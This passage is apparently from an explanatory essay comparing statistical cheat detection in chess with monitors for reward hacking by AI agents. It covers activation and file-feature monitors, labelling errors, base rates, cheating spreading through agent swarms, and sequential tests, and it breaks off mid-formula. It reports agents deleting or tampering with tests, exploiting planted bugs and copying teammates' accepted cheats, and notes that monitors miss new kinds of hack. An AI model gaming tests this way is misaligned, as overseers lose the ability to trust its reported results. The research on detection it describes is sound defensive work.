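Other classifiers use activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally for each token. Reading activations requires access to the running model, so usually only the developer or people who study open models can use these classifiers.

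Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained two versions each of a Falcon, a Llama and a Qwen model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They passed the activations of both versions through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents activations as features, only a few of which are active at once. A simple classifier then estimated the probability that each token came from the hacking version. The monitor averages these probabilities over the tokens and the last four layers, and flags a response if the average is at least 0.5.

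Wilhelm and colleagues tested the monitor on further versions trained on data in which 5% to 90% of the examples were hacks. The monitor's F1, measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The signal was strongest early in the reasoning in Llama but grew towards the end in Qwen, so stopping the monitor early would work better for some models than others.

This classifier learned to tell which version of a model had produced a token, not whether a particular response was a hack. Training on hacks may also change a model's style when it answers honestly, and the classifier could be detecting that change. Wilhelm and colleagues used a single set of reward-hacking examples, so their results do not rule this out.

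### HackTrace's use of activations

Jiang and colleagues avoided this by labelling individual rollouts from one model and comparing honest and cheating attempts at the same programming problem. Their dataset contains 173,561 rollouts, and they tested on 315 problems held out from training.

Their best monitor based only on activations, MultiMax, uses activations from two of the model's 36 layers. It scores each token and averages the eight highest scores, so a few suspicious tokens can raise the score of a long response. The model has already computed these activations, so the monitor needs no extra tokens. A combined version adds two other activation scores and the 22 file features.

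To use a self-report probe, researchers run the model again on the finished files, adding after them the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes". A classifier then examines the model's activations at the end of that answer. The result doesn't depend on the model answering honestly, because the researchers supply the answer.

| Monitor | Extra tokens | Milliseconds | ROC AUC, editable tests | ROC AUC, read-only tests | Hacks caught at a 1% false positive rate |
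|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 file features | 0 | 1.2 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B as reviewer | 1,140 | 35.7 | 0.672 | 0.995 | 68% |
| Self-report probe | 459 | 30.8 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 91% |
| MultiMax | 0 | 3.2 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 92% |
| Combined | 0 | 8.4 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 99% |

When the tests are editable, the file features do so well that activations add little ranking accuracy. MultiMax has the advantage of working before the response is finished. Its ROC AUC was 0.917 halfway through the final turn and 0.949 three quarters of the way through.

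The instructions to cheat don't seem to explain these results. When the tests were editable and "by any means necessary" was removed from the prompt, the cheating rate was 19.5%, up from 16.3%, and the monitors still worked. With read-only tests and neutral instructions, only 37 of 4,000 rollouts were hacks, too few for a precise estimate.

New kinds of hack are a bigger problem. When Jiang and colleagues left test tampering out of the training data, the ROC AUC for detecting it was only 0.76 to 0.82. In a different coding environment with a planted trap, MultiMax's AUC fell to 0.634, although another version of the activation monitor reached 0.917. A laboratory would therefore have to remeasure accuracy whenever it changed the tasks.

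### Deciding what counts as a hack

All these scores depend on someone's decision about which rollouts are hacks. Jiang and colleagues judged rollouts by what the task designer wanted, a program that works on any input, even though their prompts permitted shortcuts. CAISI also judges by the evaluator's intent. It acknowledges that its old Cybench prompts never told models not to look up answers online, and it has since rewritten its rules. The clearer prompts also reduced false positives from its reviewers.

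Whoever labels the training data for a monitor also has to decide whether failed attempts count as hacking. If an agent deletes one failing test and another test still fails, it has tried to cheat but gained nothing. Jiang and colleagues trained monitors on two sets of labels. In the first, every attempt was labelled a hack. In the second, only hacks that fooled the visible tests were, and failed attempts were labelled honest. With editable tests, MultiMax separated attempts from honest work with a ROC AUC of 0.981 after training on the first set and 0.650 after training on the second. Several other monitors trained on the second set scored far below 0.5, meaning they usually ranked attempts as less suspicious than honest work.

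### How well labellers agree

Raw agreement can look high by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In HackTrace, GPT-5.4 produced most of the labels. A person checked 305 rollouts without knowing its verdicts, using a language model to help read the code, and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 97%. With chance agreement of about 50%, κ is (0.97 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.94. Agreement on the exact type of hack was only 78.5%. In BAITBENCH, the two judges, a Claude model and a GPT model, agreed on 95% to 98% of runs, depending on the agent. Two language models can share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a person.

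People agree less on longer or vaguer tasks. In *OSReward* (2026), three annotators judged whether agents had succeeded at ordinary computer tasks, and were unanimous on 75% of the rollouts. *ATBench* (2026) had three graduate students classify unsafe rollouts. Their labels matched the benchmark's final ones in 82% to 86% of cases for the source of the risk, and in 60% to 72% for how the agent had failed. Neither study covers reward hacking, but it is probably no easier to label, since the label depends on what the designer intended.

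### What wrong labels do to the false positive rate

Suppose that a share m of the rollouts labelled honest are really hacks. If the monitor flags a share f of truly honest rollouts and a share r of the mislabelled hacks, then

reported false positive rate = (1 − m)f + mr

With m = 2%, f = 1% and r = 90%, the reported rate is 2.8%, almost three times the true one.

Errors of this size occur in practice. At first, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge only rollouts that passed the visible tests or changed the test file, and treated the rest as honest. A later review found 8,413 more attempts to cheat, about a quarter of the final total. These attempts made up 5.7% of the rollouts first treated as honest, so a perfect monitor would have had a reported false positive rate of 5.7%.

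*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports 14 apparent false positives from an activation monitor. A language model found reasoning about exploits in ten of them. Some of the ten may be real hacks, but an agent can consider an exploit and decide against it. Reviewing only the flagged cases also favours the monitor, because the review can remove false positives but cannot uncover hacks that both the labels and the monitor missed.

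The opposite error, labelling honest work as a hack, can make a monitor look safer than it is. In HackTrace, GPT-5.4 labelled some programs as hacks because they printed a constant, although that constant was the correct answer for every input. A monitor that makes the same mistake gets credit for catching a hack. This is most likely when a language model supplies both the labels and the monitor's verdicts.

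### Confessions, video and logs

Chess investigators rarely know for certain whether a player cheated. A confession or a Proctor recording can settle a case, but such cases are a poor sample for measuring how well a detector works, because they come from players who were careless or already under suspicion. Careful cheats who never confess are still counted as honest players.

Comparing these cases with the agent studies suggests that the difficulty with agents is usually agreeing on the rules. With good logs, an evaluator rarely needs a confession to establish what happened. But two evaluators could watch an agent download a newer version of a program and disagree about whether it was cheating. CAISI had to read other evaluators' published transcripts to discover that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while it had been running the benchmark with access.

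## Base rates and thresholds for a cheating verdict

An honest player reaches a z-score of 4 about once in 31,600 times. This is the chance of seeing the score if the player is innocent. To calculate the chance that the player is innocent given the score, an investigator also needs the base rate of cheating. Confusing these two chances is known as the prosecutor's fallacy, and it leads to the false conclusion that the odds are 31,600 to 1 that the player cheated.

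### How much a z-score of 4 proves

Bayes' rule makes the connection:

odds of cheating after the test = odds before the test × (chance that a cheat scores this high / chance that an honest player does)

Regan puts the base rate of cheating at between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 over the board, and between 1 in 50 and 1 in 100 online. If the lower rate is right in each case and every cheat scores at least 4, about 32 cheats and 10 honest players would reach that score among 316,000 over-the-board players. The odds that a player with that score cheated would then be only about 3 to 1. Among 316,000 online players, about 3,160 cheats and 10 honest players would reach it, so the odds would be about 300 to 1.

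Estimates of the online base rate vary widely. Former world champion Viswanathan Anand has put it at 1 in 10,000, which would bring the online odds down to 3 to 1 as well. Chess.com estimated in 2022 that fewer than 0.14% of its players ever cheat, which would give odds of at most 44 to 1.

Some cheats will also score below 4, and if half do, the over-the-board odds fall to 1.5 to 1. Regan calibrated his test so that honest players reach 4 at the stated rate, however many cheats it misses. For this test, then, he seems wrong to argue that lower sensitivity leaves the odds unchanged because brilliant honest players would also reach 4 less often.

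The calculation also groups together everyone who scores 4 or more, and the evidence is weakest against a player who scores exactly 4. Suppose cheats' z-scores follow a bell curve with the same spread as honest players' scores but centred on μ instead of 0. A score of exactly z then multiplies the odds of cheating by exp(μz − μ²/2). This multiplier is largest when μ = z, where it equals exp(z²/2), or about 3,000 for z = 4. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a player who scores exactly 4 is therefore still more likely to be innocent than guilty.

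### FIDE's thresholds

FIDE's rules, in force since November 2024, set one threshold for online chess and a higher one for over-the-board chess, where cheating is rarer. Both apply when there is no other evidence, but a lower score can support a case that has some. The last two columns of the table give the odds of cheating, assuming base rates of 1 in 100 online and 1 in 10,000 over the board. The first of these columns uses Regan's method, and the second gives an upper limit for a player exactly on the threshold.

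| Situation | Threshold | Honest players who reach it | Odds, everyone above | Odds, exactly on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, statistics alone | 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 940 to 1 | 84 to 1 |
| Over the board, statistics alone | 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 350 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
| Supporting other evidence | 2.50 | 1 in 161 | depends on the evidence | depends on the evidence |

FIDE chose these thresholds to meet a standard of proof called comfortable satisfaction, which comes from the Court of Arbitration for Sport. FIDE's *Anti Cheating Regulations 2018* placed it above a balance of probabilities and below proof beyond reasonable doubt. The standard has no official number, but Regan reads it as 99% to 99.9% confidence, and FIDE's rules use the same range. Regan prefers 99.5%, which means accepting one wrong decision in 200.

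By Regan's method, both thresholds reach that range. But the odds that a player exactly on the threshold cheated are below the 99 to 1 that 99% confidence requires, and well below it in over-the-board play. FIDE could fix this by basing the threshold on the odds for the least suspicious player it would convict, instead of the average for everyone above the threshold.

FIDE (2026) lists no change to these rules among its council's decisions up to 24 November, and an ethics ruling from the same year still cites them.

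### When there is other evidence

In April 2017, FIDE's Ethics Commission convicted two players in the first cases in which it considered statistical evidence. It banned each for two years and published its reasons in 2018.

Ivan Tetimov, rated 2158, scored 8 points in nine games at Benidorm in 2014. During the ninth game he kept his thumb over his left ear for about two hours. Afterwards he let the arbiters inspect his right ear but not his left. Arcangelo Ricciardi, rated 1829, was leading a tournament in Imperia in 2015 when a metal detector went off. The arbiters found a pendant under his shirt, with wires running to a small box in his armpit. He said it was a lucky charm and would not let them examine it.

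Regan tested the moves against four engines, after raising the players' assumed ratings to 2260 and 1968 to give them the benefit of the doubt:

| Engine | Tetimov's combined z-score | Ricciardi's combined z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Rybka (the official test) | 4.52 | 4.37 |
| Houdini | 4.50 | 4.99 |
| Komodo | 4.69 | 5.13 |
| Stockfish | 3.00 | 4.22 |

The commission wrote that without the statistics, it might have had to acquit Tetimov. It thought the other evidence against Ricciardi was probably enough by itself.

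Neither official score would reach today's over-the-board threshold of 5. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, Regan's method converts Tetimov's score of 4.52 to odds of about 32 to 1 in favour of cheating. If a cheat is 100 times as likely as an honest player to hold his ear for two hours and then refuse to have it inspected, the odds rise to 3,200 to 1. The factor of 100 is invented for this example, and someone has to estimate it in every such case. Multiplying the odds by the full factor is also valid only if the behaviour is unrelated to how well an honest player is playing.

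Regan judges phones as he judged the heavy sweater, by how many honest players would do the same thing. Suppose 1,000 honest players a year leave a switched-off phone in a bag under the chair, and it rings anyway. About once in 32 years, one of them will have a z-score of 4 or more by chance. Regan treats that as odds of about 30 to 1, which he considers too low. He would want a score of 4.27 for odds of 100 to 1, or 4.42 for 200 to 1.

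A phone found on the player is stronger evidence because fewer honest players carry one. Regan argues that even a z-score of 2.5 could then be convincing, but this holds only if honest players are very rarely caught with a phone. If 500 were caught each year, about three of them would score above 2.5. With five a year, one would score that high about once in 32 years.

### Who has to explain a high score

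Under FIDE's rules, a z-score above the threshold creates a presumption of cheating. If FIDE then brings disciplinary proceedings, the player has to prove their innocence. FIDE's *AC Regulations 2022* (2022) already contained this presumption, and FIDE (2024) lists only wording changes to it.

In the Tetimov and Ricciardi cases, the Ethics Commission heard an argument for shifting the burden to the player. Mark Watkins, a mathematician whom it had called to check Regan's evidence, compared the z-score to the athlete biological passport, an anti-doping record of an athlete's blood values. The Court of Arbitration for Sport has held that an abnormal passport does not itself prove doping but that the athlete has to explain it. Watkins said that a chess player could likewise dispute the rating used in the test, submit a different analysis, or show that he had prepared the moves at home. The player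 often knows more about these things than an investigator does. Online, the statistics may be the only evidence, so a rule that required more would let many cheats go.

In a written defence submitted a year before that hearing, Ricciardi's lawyers had argued that nobody should be convicted on statistics alone. A better objection, which does not come from the ruling, is that an honest player who got lucky has no explanation to offer. His rating is correct and he prepared nothing special, but he played unusually well in that tournament. His lack of an explanation is therefore little evidence of guilt. A new analysis would not help him much either, because FIDE has approved only Regan's method and he really did play that well.

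The figure of 1 in 3.5 million also holds only if the model is accurate for every player. If one honest player in 100 has a rating so outdated that it adds 1.7 to the z-score, as in the example of Velpula Sarayu, that player has about a 1 in 2,070 chance of reaching a z-score of 5. Most of the innocent people above the threshold would then be improving juniors. The rate across all honest players would rise to about 1 in 195,000, and the over-the-board odds would drop from 350 to 1 to about 20 to 1.

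The rule seems a reasonable way to get the player's side of the story, provided that investigators check for themselves whether the player's rating is outdated and don't count a failure to explain as further evidence. As the rule is written, the player bears the risk of an error in the model.

### Searching through many results

The look-elsewhere effect means that the more results a search covers, the more likely it is to find an extreme one by luck. If an honest result exceeds some level with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent honest results does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

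Regan writes that FIDE prize events produce nearly 100,000 player results a year. An honest player exceeds a z-score of 4 about once in 30,000 results, so about three results a year should exceed it by luck alone. About one a year should exceed 4.25, and one should exceed 5 only about every 35 years. Someone who screens every tournament with a threshold of 4 will therefore flag a few honest players each year, even though such a score would be very unlikely for a single player chosen beforehand.

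If the screening tests each result once, the base-rate calculation already accounts for the size of the search, and dividing by that size as well would count the same problem twice. With one cheat in 10,000, the 100,000 results include ten cheats and three honest outliers, so the odds that a flagged result is a cheat are about 3 to 1.

A separate correction is needed when an accuser tries several engines, statistics or stretches of games on one player and reports only the most extreme result. The z-score for that result is valid only if the accuser chose that test in advance. With 20 independent tries, an honest player has a 2.7% chance of at least one z-score above 3, compared with 0.135% for a single try.

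### Nakamura's 46 games

Hikaru Nakamura, a five-time US champion, won 45 of 46 games on Chess.com and drew the other. Each player had three minutes per game. In November 2023 Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion whom Topalov's team had accused in 2006, drew attention to the streak. He published a table that rated Nakamura's performance at 3627, although his actual rating was about 3300. *Professor Finds Nakamura’s Winning Streaks Statistically Normal, Kramnik Dismisses It* reports that Kramnik called for an investigation without explicitly accusing Nakamura. Nakamura replied that Kramnik had cherry-picked 46 games out of more than 3,500.

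Chess.com's chief executive asked Jeffrey Rosenthal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, for an independent analysis and gave him the data. In *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*, Rosenthal (2025) counts 57,421 games that Nakamura played on the site over ten years. Nakamura's longest runs include 116 straight wins in one day, against opponents rated about 1,500 points below him on average.

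Rosenthal uses coin flips to show the danger of picking out a streak. The probability of getting 12 heads in 12 flips is 1 in 4,096, but when he ran simulations of 10,000 flips each, 69.8% of them contained a run of at least 12 heads.

For chess, Rosenthal fitted formulas to 293,047 games by seven top players. If A is White's rating and B is Black's,

White's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B + 18)/381))

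chance of a draw = 0.12 × exp(−((A − B + 19)/417)²)

The 18 and 19 account for the small advantage of moving first. The chance of a win is the expected score minus half the chance of a draw. Rosenthal also checked whether Nakamura had hot streaks, in which doing better than expected in one game predicts doing so again in the next. He found almost no such correlation, so he could treat the games as independent after accounting for the ratings. He concluded that chance could easily produce the streaks.

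A rough calculation with his formulas shows why. Nakamura's opponents in the 46 games were rated 2933 on average, so he should have won about 87% of the games and drawn about 6%. He would score at least 45.5 points in a particular set of 46 such games about 0.8% of the time. But 3,500 games contain 76 separate blocks of 46. If his opponents were always that weak, there would be about a 44% chance that at least one block reached 45.5, and counting streaks that straddle two blocks would raise this further. Nakamura also faced stronger opponents, so Rosenthal's calculation uses the ratings in each game.

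Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, applied Bayes' rule instead. They put Nakamura's chance of winning each game at 0.8916, which makes the chance of exactly 45 wins in 46 games 0.0286. They took Anand's 1 in 10,000 as the base rate of cheating and assumed that a cheat would certainly produce this result. The odds of innocence are 10,000 × 0.0286 = 286 to 1, a probability of 99.65%. With a base rate of 1 in 500, that probability falls to 93.5%.

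Several of their assumptions matter:

- The 0.8916 is an expected score, which counts draws as half a win, but Maharaj and colleagues used it as the chance of winning. With Rosenthal's formulas, the chance of exactly 45 wins and a draw is only about 0.6%. At the same base rate, the probability of innocence falls to about 98%.
- A cheat would not always score 45.5 out of 46. If he did so one time in ten, the odds of innocence would be ten times higher.
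- They used the average rating difference for every game. They argue that this makes little difference because Nakamura was so much stronger than his opponents.

Maharaj and colleagues also reject Nakamura's complaint about cherry-picking, but the complaint seems fair. They cite the likelihood principle, under which the reason for stopping data collection does not affect what the data mean. But Kramnik selected the 46 games from a much longer record, and the principle does not justify leaving out the rest.

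FIDE's Fair Play Commission later asked experts to review the matter as part of a disciplinary case against Kramnik. FIDE's *Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik* summarises their findings. Regan and another expert, Sonas, judged Rosenthal's method and conclusions sound. The grandmaster David Smerdon applied Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found streaks consistent with normal variation. Regan also found no evidence of cheating in Nakamura's Titled Tuesday games. This finding is more informative than the streak because it concerns the quality of the moves.

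Kramnik objected that he studies "overperforming streaks", not winning streaks, and that the experts had misrepresented his method. Because he had not fully disclosed that method, the ethics chamber held that the review could not definitively prove his system unreliable, although it praised the experts' work. The ruling leaves open whether some undisclosed statistic of Kramnik's is reliable, but it does not make the 46 games suspicious.

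### How often agents hack

The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that reads an agent's rollouts. Suppose it catches 80% of hacks and flags 1% of honest rollouts. If a share b of all rollouts are hacks, then

precision = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.01(1 − b))

With a base rate of b = 0.1%, the monitor's precision is about 7%, so about 13 out of 14 flagged rollouts are honest. The same monitor has a precision of 97% when b = 30%.

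Measured hacking rates cover this whole range and more. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked about 40 times as often on RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) as on HCAST (mostly software tasks). METR thought this was probably because agents on RE-Bench could see the whole scoring program. The table compares these counts with figures from 2026 and shows the precision the imaginary monitor would have at each rate.

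| Measurement | Setting | Share that hacked | Precision of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | o3 on HCAST | 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) | 37% |
| METR, 2025 | o3 on RE-Bench | 39 of 128 (30%) | 97% |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-8B, read-only tests, neutral prompt | 37 of 4,000 (0.9%) | 43% |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-8B, editable tests, neutral prompt | 19.5% | 95% |
| Roth and colleagues, 2026 | Inserting text into the opponent's view, average of 12 models | 3.8% | 76% |
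| Roth and colleagues, 2026 | Exploiting a planted bug, average of 12 models | 34.8% | 98% |
| Phan and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra at chess, altered prompt | 3 of 20 (15%) | 93% |
| Phan and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra at chess, original prompt | 18 of 20 (90%) | over 99% |

No single figure here is a base rate for agents in general. Jiang and colleagues found a twentyfold difference in one model when they changed whether it could edit the tests, and Phan and colleagues found a sixfold difference when they changed the prompt. Most of these environments contain loopholes that researchers planted or left open on purpose, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary work.

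An examiner can try to estimate the base rate from the monitor's own flags. If the monitor flags a share f of all rollouts, then

b = (f − 0.01) / (0.8 − 0.01)

This resembles Chess.com's estimate of cheating in Titled Tuesday, which subtracted the unusual performances expected by chance. The method works well when hacking is common. If the monitor flags 25% of rollouts, b is about 30%, and a small error in the false positive rate hardly changes it. But if the monitor flags 1.08%, b is 0.1%, and an actual false positive rate of 1.08% would mean there were no hacks. When hacking is rare, an examiner has to check the flagged rollouts by other means to estimate how common it is.

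### What a strict threshold would require

Suppose a laboratory wanted 99% precision, the lower end of Regan's range, when 0.1% of rollouts are hacks. A monitor that caught 80% of the hacks could flag at most about one honest rollout in 124,000. That rate is close to FIDE's online threshold, which an honest player reaches once in 94,000 results. This comparison with chess is an inference.

To show that a monitor is this good, the laboratory would need roughly 370,000 rollouts that it knew to be honest, more than twice as many as HACKTRACE contains in total. This is because a monitor that flags none of n honest rollouts could still have a true false positive rate as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. FIDE relies on the bell curve to estimate such small probabilities, but there is no reason to expect a language model's suspicion scores to follow one.

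A second check is usually more practical. If two monitors each catch 80% of hacks and flag 1% of honest rollouts, and their errors are independent, then requiring both to flag a rollout raises precision from 7% to 86% at a base rate of 0.1%. The pair would catch only 64% of hacks. Two language models that read the same transcript will often make the same errors, so pairing them would raise precision by less. A held-out test of the agent's work is more likely than a second model to make different errors.

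### When cheating spreads

These calculations treat each rollout as an independent draw from a population with a fixed base rate. That assumption fails when agents can see what their teammates do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Vaid reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents kept cheating on new tasks.

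In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The imaginary monitor's flags would have a precision of about 98% for agents with a cheating neighbour and about 62% for the others. An examiner should therefore use a different base rate for each group. Regan makes a similar point about chess tournaments, where an outlier is more likely to be a cheat if officials have already caught several others.

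When cheating spreads between agents, totals also become harder to interpret. Suppose each of 256 agents cheats with probability 10%, so we expect about 26 cheats. If the agents acted independently, the standard deviation would be 4.8, and 50 cheats would give a z-score of about 5. With a correlation ρ between every pair of agents, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 255ρ. A correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation to about 25, and the same 50 cheats give a z-score of only about 1. The correlation is invented, but the example shows how a swarm with an ordinary average rate could sometimes produce a burst of cheating that looks like a change in the model.

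An examiner can avoid much of this problem by running many separate swarms and treating each swarm as one observation. Ten runs of 256 agents would then count as ten results, not 2,560.

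## Testing repeatedly during a match or a training run

FIDE set its thresholds for a single test on a fixed set of games. But an arbiter may want to run the test after every round, and a laboratory may want to check a model after every training step. Each extra test gives an honest player another chance to exceed the threshold by luck.

Suppose an organiser follows an honest player for 60 games and flags the player if any game has a p-value below 1%. (The p-value is the chance that honest play would look at least this suspicious.) If the games are independent, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.99^60, or 45%. Comparing the running z-score with the 1% threshold after each game flags fewer honest players, about 8% over 60 games, because each running total shares most of its games with the one before. If monitoring never stops, an honest player's running z-score will eventually pass any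 fixed threshold.

### A bet against the player's honesty

Turk and Polson avoid this problem by turning the test into a running bet. They convert the p-value p of each game into a factor

f(p) = (1 − p + p log p) / (p (log p)²)

where log is the natural logarithm, and multiply the factors of all games so far. They flag the player when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the false positive rate they are willing to accept. With α = 0.01, the product has to reach 100.

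A hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and, in every game, bets all his money that the player is cheating. A game with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies his money by 4.45, and a typical honest game, with a p-value of 0.5, multiplies it by 0.64. He breaks even when the p-value is about 1/6.

The formula comes from Vovk and Wang's *E-values* (2019), which gives it as one way to turn a p-value into an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Under the null hypothesis, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so f averages exactly 1. Turk and Polson give the average as 0.964 and therefore call the test slightly conservative. Numerical integration gives their figure if it starts at 10⁻¹² instead of 0, which leaves out the range where f is largest. The error doesn't affect the guarantee, which requires only that the average be at most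 1.

That guarantee is Ville's inequality. For an honest player,

P(the product ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as he has 100 dollars, and let q be the probability that he ever gets there. His average final wealth is at least 100q. But each factor averages at most 1, whatever happened in earlier games, so his average wealth can't exceed the dollar he started with, and q is at most 1/100. This argument holds for any number of games, so an arbiter can check after every game, and stop or continue for any reason, without pushing the false positive rate above α. A running measure of evidence with this property is called an e-process.

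The argument depends on each p-value being valid given the games before it. Turk and Polson assume the games are independent and acknowledge that fatigue or momentum would require a version that takes earlier games into account.

### A simulated match

Turk and Polson tested the method only on synthetic data. In their simulated games of 40 moves, an honest player's moves get worse as positions get harder, whereas a cheat's moves improve just after a hard position. Each p-value reflects how unusual a game's pattern is compared with 800 simulated honest games. This is their record of one match by a blatant cheat:

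| Game | p-value | Factor | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.026 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.88 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 0.122 | 1.15 | 2.55 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 17.75 | 45.25 |
| 5 | 0.499 | 0.64 | 28.92 |
| 6 | 0.147 | 1.06 | 30.53 |
| 7 | 0.720 | 0.56 | 17.08 |
| 8 | 0.393 | 0.70 | 11.95 |
| 9 | 0.270 | 0.81 | 9.73 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 17.75 | 172.64 |

Games 4 and 10 supply nearly all the evidence, and the ordinary games between them cancel most of what game 4 added. Both have a factor of 17.75, which is the maximum because a p-value based on 800 honest games cannot fall below 1 in 801, however strange the game is. A larger sample of honest games would allow larger factors for such games.

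Turk and Polson simulated 400 matches of up to 60 games at each level of help, with a threshold of 100:

| Level of help | ROC AUC for a single game | Flagged within 60 games | Median games to a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | – |
| Subtle | 0.53 | 0.8% | – |
| Mild | 0.56 | 2.5% | – |
| Moderate | 0.62 | 46% | 27 |
| Blatant | 0.71 | 98% | 14 |

A single game is weak evidence even against a blatant cheat, so the method combines evidence from many games. Under blatant help, the natural logarithm of the product grows by 0.313 per game on average. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the product should reach 100 after about 15 games, which is close to the simulated median. Subtle help is practically undetectable, so staying below the threshold does not show that a player is innocent.

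These figures are probably optimistic for real chess. The simulated cheats differ from honest players in exactly the pattern the test measures, and the honest comparison games come from the same simulation as the honest matches.

### Ten thousand players

Turk and Polson write that their test "needs no multiple-testing correction as players and events accumulate". This is right for events, provided the arbiter carries the same product over from one event to the next. If the arbiter restarts it at 1 for every event, an honest player faces a new risk of up to 1% of being wrongly flagged each time.

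The guarantee applies to each player separately, so the look-elsewhere effect still arises when testing many players. With 10,000 honest players and α = 0.01, the test can flag up to 100 of them on average. In their remarks on ethics, Turk and Polson advise using rules for combining e-values when monitoring many players.

One such rule is to average all the players' products. The average is a valid e-value no matter how the players' games are related, but a high average indicates only that somebody cheated, not who.

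A simple correction that does identify players raises the threshold from 1/α to K/α, where K is the number of players. With 10,000 players and α = 1%, the threshold rises from 100 to 1,000,000, and the chance of ever flagging any honest player is at most 1%. The number of games needed to catch a cheat grows much more slowly than the threshold, because the evidence multiplies from game to game. At the simulated growth rate, a blatant cheat would reach 1,000,000 in about 44 games, compared with 15 games to reach 100.

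*Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) discusses a more lenient rule called e-BH. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged players who are honest, to α. The arbiter sorts the products from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th product is at least K/(kα), and flags the top k players. If 50 of the 10,000 players have products of at least 20,000, he can flag all 50. A blatant cheat would reach a product of 20,000 in about 32 games.

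Under e-BH, a player can lose a flag. His product may fall after a few ordinary games, and his removal from the list raises the threshold for everyone else. An arbiter who wants flags to be permanent might instead judge players by the highest product each has reached. This is safe for a single player, and for many players whose data are independent. But Tavyrikov and colleagues constructed an example with two dependent e-processes in which the false discovery rate rose to about 1.08α.

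One of their remedies amounts to treating the highest product M as a p-value of 1/M and applying f again to that p-value. This sharply reduces high products, so a peak of 1,000,000 counts as only about 5,200. With 10,000 players and α = 0.01, e-BH using these reduced values is more lenient than the simple threshold of 1,000,000 only if it flags more than 190 players.

Using everybody's results to decide when to stop can also invalidate the e-BH guarantee. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that the guarantee still holds if the streams of data are independent, but can fail if one stream helps predict another's future results. For example, two honest players may have prepared the same opening together, so that one's success in round 1 predicts the other's in round 2. The guarantee for the simple threshold K/α holds even with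 this kind of dependence.

### Checking an agent while it works

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies an e-process within a single rollout. A second model scores each step the agent takes. After each step, the evidence is the probability of the scores so far in failed rollouts divided by their probability in successful ones. The test predicts failure, but a laboratory could set it up to detect reward hacking by using hacked and honest rollouts in place of failed and successful ones.

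Ville's inequality would give the threshold if that ratio were known exactly. Sadhuka and colleagues had to estimate it from examples, and estimation errors can break the guarantee. On the HotpotQA question set, with a permitted false alarm rate of 40%, a threshold based on Ville's inequality stopped 41% of the successful rollouts. They therefore prefer to record the highest evidence that each successful rollout in a calibration set reached, and put the threshold near the top of those values. This lowered false alarms to 31%, while the share of failures caught fell from 84% to 78%.

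A threshold based on each rollout's peak score already allows for repeated looks, so the e-process may not be needed. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared a single threshold, calibrated on the raw scores, with two versions of E-valuator on mathematics problems and harmful conversations. The threshold caught a similar share of bad outputs and raised alarms earlier. The version of E-valuator that relied on Ville's inequality exceeded its false alarm limit on one of the two models used for the mathematics problems. However, Sadhuka and colleagues had found that a calibrated threshold on raw scores caught only 36% of failures on HotpotQA, so the better choice seems to depend on the scores.

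A chess organiser could do the same for a nine-round tournament by simulating honest players and recording their highest running z-scores. The advantage of an e-process is clearer when nobody knows how long the monitoring will last.

### Finding when behaviour changed

The e-process tests whether a player was honest throughout. In a training run, the model may behave honestly for hundreds of steps before it discovers a loophole, and the laboratory wants to know when that happened. The e-process is slow to detect such a change because the earlier honest behavior offsets the later evidence of cheating. In Turk and Polson's simulation, the logarithm of an honest player's product falls by 0.292 per game, to about −17.5 after 60 games. If the player then started cheating blatantly, the product would take about 71 more games to reach 100.

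The CUSUM (cumulative sum) rule, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, keeps a running total of the evidence that a change has happened. After each batch of data, the examiner adds a log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the batch is if the change has happened than if it has not. The examiner resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold h.

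Suppose a monitor flags 1% of rollouts before the change and 3% after it. For the imaginary monitor described earlier, which catches 80% of hacks and flags 1% of honest rollouts, this corresponds to hacking rising from nothing to about 2.5% of rollouts. A batch of n rollouts with k flags changes the total S to

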